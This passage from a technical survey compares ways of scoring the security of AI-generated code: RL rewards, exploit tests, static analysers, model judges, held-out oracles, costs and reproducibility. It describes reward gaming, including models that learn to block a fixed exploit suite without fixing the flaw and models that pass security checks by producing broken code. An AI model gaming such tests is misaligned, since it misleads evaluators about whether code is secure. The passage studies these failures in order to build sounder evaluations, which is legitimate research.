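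*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) presents SecCoderX, which takes its security reward from a model trained to detect vulnerabilities. SecCoderX also rewards each answer for being similar in length and structure to one that the code-generating model wrote before reinforcement learning, rather than testing whether the code works. Very short or empty answers receive a negative reward even if they are secure.

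This removes the incentive to return nothing, but similarity is only a rough measure of whether a program works. A small change can break a program, and a proper fix can change its length a lot. Version B has seven lines and version A has four, so a strict length reward would penalise the added check, much as a limit on complexity would.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) rewards functionality directly, by running tests, and subtracts a penalty for serious findings from Bandit. It gives partial credit for functionality because few programs pass every test. Without it, nearly all programs would score zero, and the model would have little to learn from.

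The choice of tasks also affects what a model can learn from a security reward. *SecureCodeRL* uses competitive programming problems, in which a program reads text and prints an answer. Such programs rarely handle file uploads or database queries, so the security penalty may seldom apply. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) instead builds its training prompts from real vulnerabilities, to put the model in situations where it could easily repeat them.

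Training can also improve security only on the weaknesses it covers. Sun and colleagues tested this with model editing, which changes a small part of a model's parameters. They used 710 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, covering nine types of weakness, as examples, with no reward from an analyser. They then used CodeQL to score the edited models on those nine types and on 17 others. The two groups shared no CodeQL rules.

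Editing often raised the share of secure programs by 15% to 25% on the nine familiar weakness types, but most editing methods kept only part of that gain on the other 17. The edited models also did worse on general programming tasks. Further training on working code raised pass@1 by 12 to 16 points over the best editing method and largely preserved the security gains. But CodeQL scored both groups of weaknesses, so the test doesn't show whether the gains extend to flaws that CodeQL misses.

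### Do exploit tests resist optimisation better?

The argument for using exploit tests as a target is that a program that fails them has to change its behaviour to pass. A pattern rule can stop matching after a change that doesn't affect security, such as renaming a variable.

An exploit suite contains a limited number of attacks, so a model may learn to block them without fixing the underlying flaw. This is easier if the suite is public or its inputs are predictable. Without functional tests, a model can also score well by producing broken code. On BaxBench, FDSP with Bandit reduced the share of DeepSeek's applications that were exploited from 32% to zero, but only 2.4% of the applications still worked.

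Liang and colleagues tested whether repairs guided by one set of tests also withstand other attacks. They divided the tests for each task into visible ones, which could guide the model, and hidden ones, used only to score the final program. The hidden tests differed from the visible ones by more than a changed value. For example, they could use a different encoding or build the attack in another way.

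The experiment began with 465 programs, which the models could each revise up to twice. When the models received short, structured reports of visible failures, 80 programs that had failed the hidden tests passed them all after revision, and no program got worse. With the full error logs, 83 programs improved and three got worse. The repairs often worked against attacks the models had not seen, which supports the case for exploit tests.

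Yet some programs passed every visible test and still failed hidden ones, whichever form of feedback the models received. In one part of the study, which used 11 tasks, the models revised only 21 of the 110 initial programs in response to visible failures, and four of those revisions passed the hidden tests. Once a program passes the visible tests, the model receives no feedback about its remaining flaws.

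Feedback may not have caused those hidden failures, because a program written without feedback can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. To measure the effect of feedback, an evaluator would have to compare how often this happens with and without it.

The quality of the tests probably matters too. For two of their three benchmarks, Liang and colleagues accepted a set of tests only if a secure program passed it and a working but vulnerable program failed its security tests. SecGent checks that the tests it generates are well formed and can run, but not that they correctly classify programs already known to be secure or vulnerable. This may be one reason its feedback damaged more programs, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

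These results favour exploit tests over analyser alerts as a source of feedback, but the models had only two chances to revise each program. Reinforcement learning can involve many more attempts against the same tests, which gives a model more chances to find insecure code that passes them. *PurpCode*, SecCoderX and *SecureCodeRL* don't show whether exploit tests would remain reliable under such training, because their security rewards come from analysers or a detection model.

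Evaluators can make exploit tests less predictable. In some of its tests, *AutoBaxBuilder* plants a pseudorandom string on the target system and requires the exploit to retrieve it. If the string changes with each run, a model can't learn to pass by writing code that withholds one particular value. It could still learn to write code that blocks a fixed attack, so the evaluator also needs to vary the attack.

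### Held-out oracles

A held-out oracle is used only to score the result, and not for feedback, selection or training. In the example at the start of this section, the taint query reports no flaws after training. A held-out exploit test that sends an encoded file name would break version D and show that 40% of the answers are insecure.

The held-out oracle should have different blind spots from the one used as a target. When FDSP used Bandit to guide DeepSeek on RiskyPy, the share of programs that Semgrep flagged also fell, from 90% to 29%. This is not fully independent confirmation, because the two analysers' rules overlap. By GPT-5.1's verdicts, the share of working, secure programs rose by only 14 points.

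Developers also have to avoid using the held-out score to choose between models. Suppose a team trains 20 equally secure versions of a model and publishes the best held-out score. If each score has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the published score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. The team can avoid this by scoring the chosen version on new tasks.

It helps to publish both oracles' scores from before and after the optimisation, because similar final scores can make the analysers look like a better guide to security than they are. Without guidance, 10% of DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs worked and raised no alerts, and 52% worked and were secure according to GPT-5.1. With Steering, these figures were 57% and 64%. The analysers' score therefore rose by 47 percentage points, while the GPT-5.1 score rose by 12.

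## What each measure costs to build, run and repeat

Keeping a second oracle in reserve means paying for two ways to judge the same code. Published costs are hard to compare because some cover writing the tests, some running them, and others generating the code to be tested.

### Scoring one program

Pourleyli and colleagues timed three kinds of oracle. Bandit and Semgrep scanned all 1,355 files in 77 seconds. GPT-5.4 nano then looked for weaknesses in the 654 files with clean scans, which took 10.5 hours and 24.6 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It then attacked the 394 weaknesses it suspected, which took another 18.2 hours and 71.7 million tokens. The table gives these totals per item.

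| Work | Time per item | Tokens per item |
|---|---|---|
| Static scan of one file | 0.06 seconds | 0 |
| Model search of one file, five runs | 58 seconds | 38,000 |
| Model attack on one suspected weakness, five runs | 166 seconds | 182,000 |

A single attack run took a median of 25 seconds, but the slowest took more than 20 minutes.

*Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026) converts token counts to dollars using the prices of Qwen-Plus, a commercial model ($0.40 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens). At those prices, the model search would cost 2 to 5 cents per file, and the attacks would cost 7 to 22 cents per suspected weakness.

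The model confirmed 120 weaknesses, so searching and attacking together took about 14 minutes and 800,000 tokens per confirmed weakness. This figure depends heavily on the code, as the model confirmed 106 of 315 suspected weaknesses in RedCode and 2 of 37 in SecurityEval. Assuming every attack took the same time, the attacks alone took about 8 minutes per confirmed weakness in RedCode and 51 minutes in SecurityEval.

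Running a prepared exploit uses no tokens. The time limits in A.S.E 2.0 allow at most nine minutes to build, test and attack a program. Yu and colleagues report a total cost of $38,000 for about 100,000 generated programs and agent runs, or 38 cents each. Most of that was probably spent on generating the code, which an evaluator has to pay for whichever oracle they use.

Static analysis can be slower than a model. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), CodeQL took about 190 to 210 seconds on each of six small projects, while GPT-4.1 took 4 to 13 seconds. But *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* reports that CodeQL finished within seconds on average, and that tools which query a model many times per project took much longer. The two papers used different code and computers, but CodeQL also has to build a database before it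 can run any query. Scanning many generated programs together spreads that setup time across them.

A more expensive model judge isn't necessarily a better one. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on finding vulnerabilities in ten small JavaScript projects. Claude Opus 4.6 at a medium setting cost 6 cents per project and agreed more closely with the reference findings than Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting, which cost 36 cents. However, the reference findings came from Snyk's own analyser, so the comparison measures agreement with Snyk's product rather than accuracy.

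Complexity metrics need only a parser and take little compute. Human review takes the most work to scale, because somebody has to read every new program. At an assumed five minutes each, the 1,080 programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's study would take one reviewer 90 hours.

Evaluators can also save money by using fewer tasks. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, choose tasks with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. If an agent has ability θ and a task has difficulty β, the chance p that the agent solves the task is

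p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where α measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. The information a task gives about ability is α²p(1 − p), so a task that an agent solves half the time is about five times as informative as an equally sharp one that it solves 95% of the time. On tasks that asked agents to repair vulnerabilities, this method needed up to 29.5% fewer tasks than simpler ways of choosing them, for comparable estimates of ability.

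### Building the oracle

Static analysis takes little work to set up because other people have already written the rules, but adding a new rule takes more time and money. *QLCoder* produced CodeQL queries at an average of $2.90 and 62 minutes each. Only about half of them worked as intended, so each working query cost closer to $6.

Exploit tests built by experts require much more labour. For A.S.E 2.0, ten experts reduced 1,236 vulnerability records to 145 tasks, and two of them performed every manual step independently. Rebuilding the old environment for one vulnerability takes several person-hours, and the experts selected 236 vulnerabilities to rebuild but kept only 144. If each attempt took four hours, rebuilding alone would take about 6.5 hours per finished task. The experts also wrote descriptions, tests and exploits, and 38 tasks needed a second round of review.

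Language models can do some of this work, as *AutoBaxBuilder* shows for web applications. *SEC-bench* (2025) and *NICE* (2026) describe systems that reproduce publicly recorded vulnerabilities in working environments.

| System | Product | Average model cost |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoBaxBuilder* | Description, functional tests and exploits for one scenario | $3.90 |
| *SEC-bench* | One verified reproduction of a vulnerability | $0.87 |
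| *NICE* | One attempt to reproduce a vulnerability | $0.73 |

To turn the two cheaper products into tests of generated code, an evaluator would still have to remove the vulnerable part of the project, describe what a model should write in its place, and check that the functional tests cover that part.

Low averages may also reflect easy cases. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tried three agents on 80 real vulnerabilities. The agents did well on flaws in simple libraries but consistently failed on services with several components and a login, which tests of access control often need. Newer agents may do better.

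Even when a scenario is generated successfully, an expert still needs to check it. *AutoBaxBuilder* estimates that this takes 15 minutes, compared with three hours to write a scenario by hand.

The more often evaluators reuse a test, the less its building cost matters. Each scenario works with 14 web frameworks, so testing 20 models once on each framework produces 280 programs and spreads the $3.90 building cost to 1.4 cents per program. Having an agent write a new attack for each program would cost 7 to 22 cents per suspected weakness at the Qwen-Plus prices. On model costs alone, the prepared scenario becomes cheaper after between 18 and 54 programs.

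### Getting the same answer twice

An unchanged static analyser should give the same results every time, and Snyk's did in all five scans that Tal and colleagues ran on each project. Keeping an analyser unchanged is difficult, however. Pourleyli and colleagues give exact version numbers for Bandit and Semgrep, but they used Semgrep's `auto` setting, which selects rules from an online collection that can change. *AutoBaxBuilder* notes that many analysers are paid services that vendors update continuously, so an outside researcher may be unable to obtain an old version.

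Code that doesn't compile also makes scan results harder to reproduce. Shahid and colleagues found syntax errors, unsupported libraries and platform incompatibilities in the C and C++ files they wanted to scan. A second team with one more library installed could compile more of the same files and so report more findings.

The results of running a program can also depend on the test environment. Some of the programs that Egli and Balebako ran failed because they needed a file that did not exist, such as `password.txt`. A container with that file could have given a different pass rate.

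Time and memory limits can affect the results of exploit tests. A program that builds in four minutes on one computer may exceed the five-minute limit of A.S.E 2.0 on a slower one. Pourleyli and colleagues gave each container 256 MB of memory, which could affect whether an attack that exhausts memory appears to succeed. Unstable start-up scripts can also change results, as they did for three tasks in A.S.E 2.0.

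Model judges can give different results even when the code, prompt and environment stay the same. Tal and colleagues ran each model configuration five times per project. Of the 161 distinct reports that did not match Snyk's reference findings, 80 appeared in only one run. Matching reports were much more stable, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five runs. Overall scores varied little, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 3.5 percentage points, so a model's average can be repeatable even when the list of warnings changes from scan to scan.

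In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three identical runs, although Gemini came close. *CIPHER* (2026) notes that small changes to the judge's prompt or output format can also shift scores. To limit this, it uses a fixed list of weaknesses, requires the judge to cite lines of code, and combines several verdicts.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, makes runs only a little more repeatable when an agent makes many decisions. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if two runs make the same choice at each of L steps with a probability of at most κ, the chance that they match throughout is at most κ^L. With 100 steps and κ = 0.99, that chance is at most about 37%. Using ordinary software for some of the decisions therefore helps more. Two runs that make different choices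 can still reach the same verdict.

Taking the majority verdict from several runs of a judge makes its verdicts more stable. If a judge gives its usual verdict on a program 80% of the time, two single runs agree 68% of the time. Two majority votes of five runs each agree 89% of the time, but each vote costs five times as much as a single run.

The generated code can vary too. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran each prompt ten times, and about 81% of runs gave the prompt's most common verdict, but some of the disagreement among runs may come from differences in the code. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) uses three separately generated solutions per model and task to measure how much a model's security results vary between samples. To measure the oracle's own variation, an evaluator has to rerun the oracle on the same stored code.

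For somebody else to reproduce a score, the evaluator should publish:

- the tasks, prompts, exact model versions, sampling settings and number of answers per task, together with the generated code
- the analyser's version, a copy of its rules, and the severity levels and CWE entries that count as insecure
- the judge's model version, prompt, temperature, number of runs and voting rule
- the tests and exploits, the container image, the hardware, and all limits on time, memory and network access
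- the number of samples requested, produced, built, executed and scored, with the treatment of refusals, timeouts and infrastructure failures

The last item needs precise definitions. Pourleyli and colleagues report 1,304 container executions but 1,970 attack runs. Either the first figure covers only some of the runs, or at least a third of the runs produced a verdict without executing any code. *SEC-bench Pro* usefully records whether each agent used up its 90 minutes, so readers can tell timeouts from other failures.

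### Layered scoring

To save money, evaluators can use a cheap scan or a model judge to decide which programs to attack. If only flagged programs go on to the exploit test, then

overall recall = recall of the scan × recall of the exploit test on flagged programs

Overall recall cannot exceed the scan's recall, however good the exploits are. If the scan catches 60% of insecure programs and the exploits work on 90% of those, overall recall is 54%.

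The results from Yu and colleagues show how layering would have affected A.S.E 2.0, where both oracles evaluated 28,984 working programs. The table treats the exploit results as correct.

| Programs attacked | Exploit runs | Exploitable programs missed | Working programs scored secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28,984 | 0 | 24% |
| Only flagged ones, with the rest accepted | 15,068 | 8,778 | 55% |
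| Only unflagged ones, with the rest rejected | 13,916 | 0 | 18% |

Attacking only the flagged programs would have cut exploit runs by 48% but made the code appear more than twice as secure. Rejecting every flagged program avoids those misses but also rejects 1,901 programs that resisted the exploit.

A model judge with high recall misses fewer flaws but may not save many exploit tests. If 20% of programs were insecure, Claude Opus 5, at the error rates it had with AWS's direct prompt, would send 52% of all programs to the exploit test and miss 5% of the insecure ones. GPT-5.6 Sol would miss only 1% but send 94%, so the evaluator could just as well run the exploit test on every program.

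Skipping programs in which the model flagged nothing saves the most when an agent has to write each attack. Attacking the 419 such files for just one weakness each would have taken Pourleyli and colleagues about 19 more hours and 76 million more tokens, roughly doubling the resources used for the attacks. With prepared exploits, skipping a program saves only a few minutes of computer time.

Evaluators can correct for the scan's misses by also running the exploit against a random sample of unflagged programs. In A.S.E 2.0, a 10% sample would contain about 1,392 unflagged programs, and the exploit would succeed against about 878 of them. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 8,780 missed programs, compared with a true count of 8,778. Testing this sample and all the flagged programs would take 57% as many exploit runs as testing every program. The security score's margin of error would be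 about one percentage point if the programs were independent, but it would be larger in practice because many programs answer the same task. The sample corrects the model's overall score, but evaluators still wouldn't know which of the remaining unflagged programs are exploitable.
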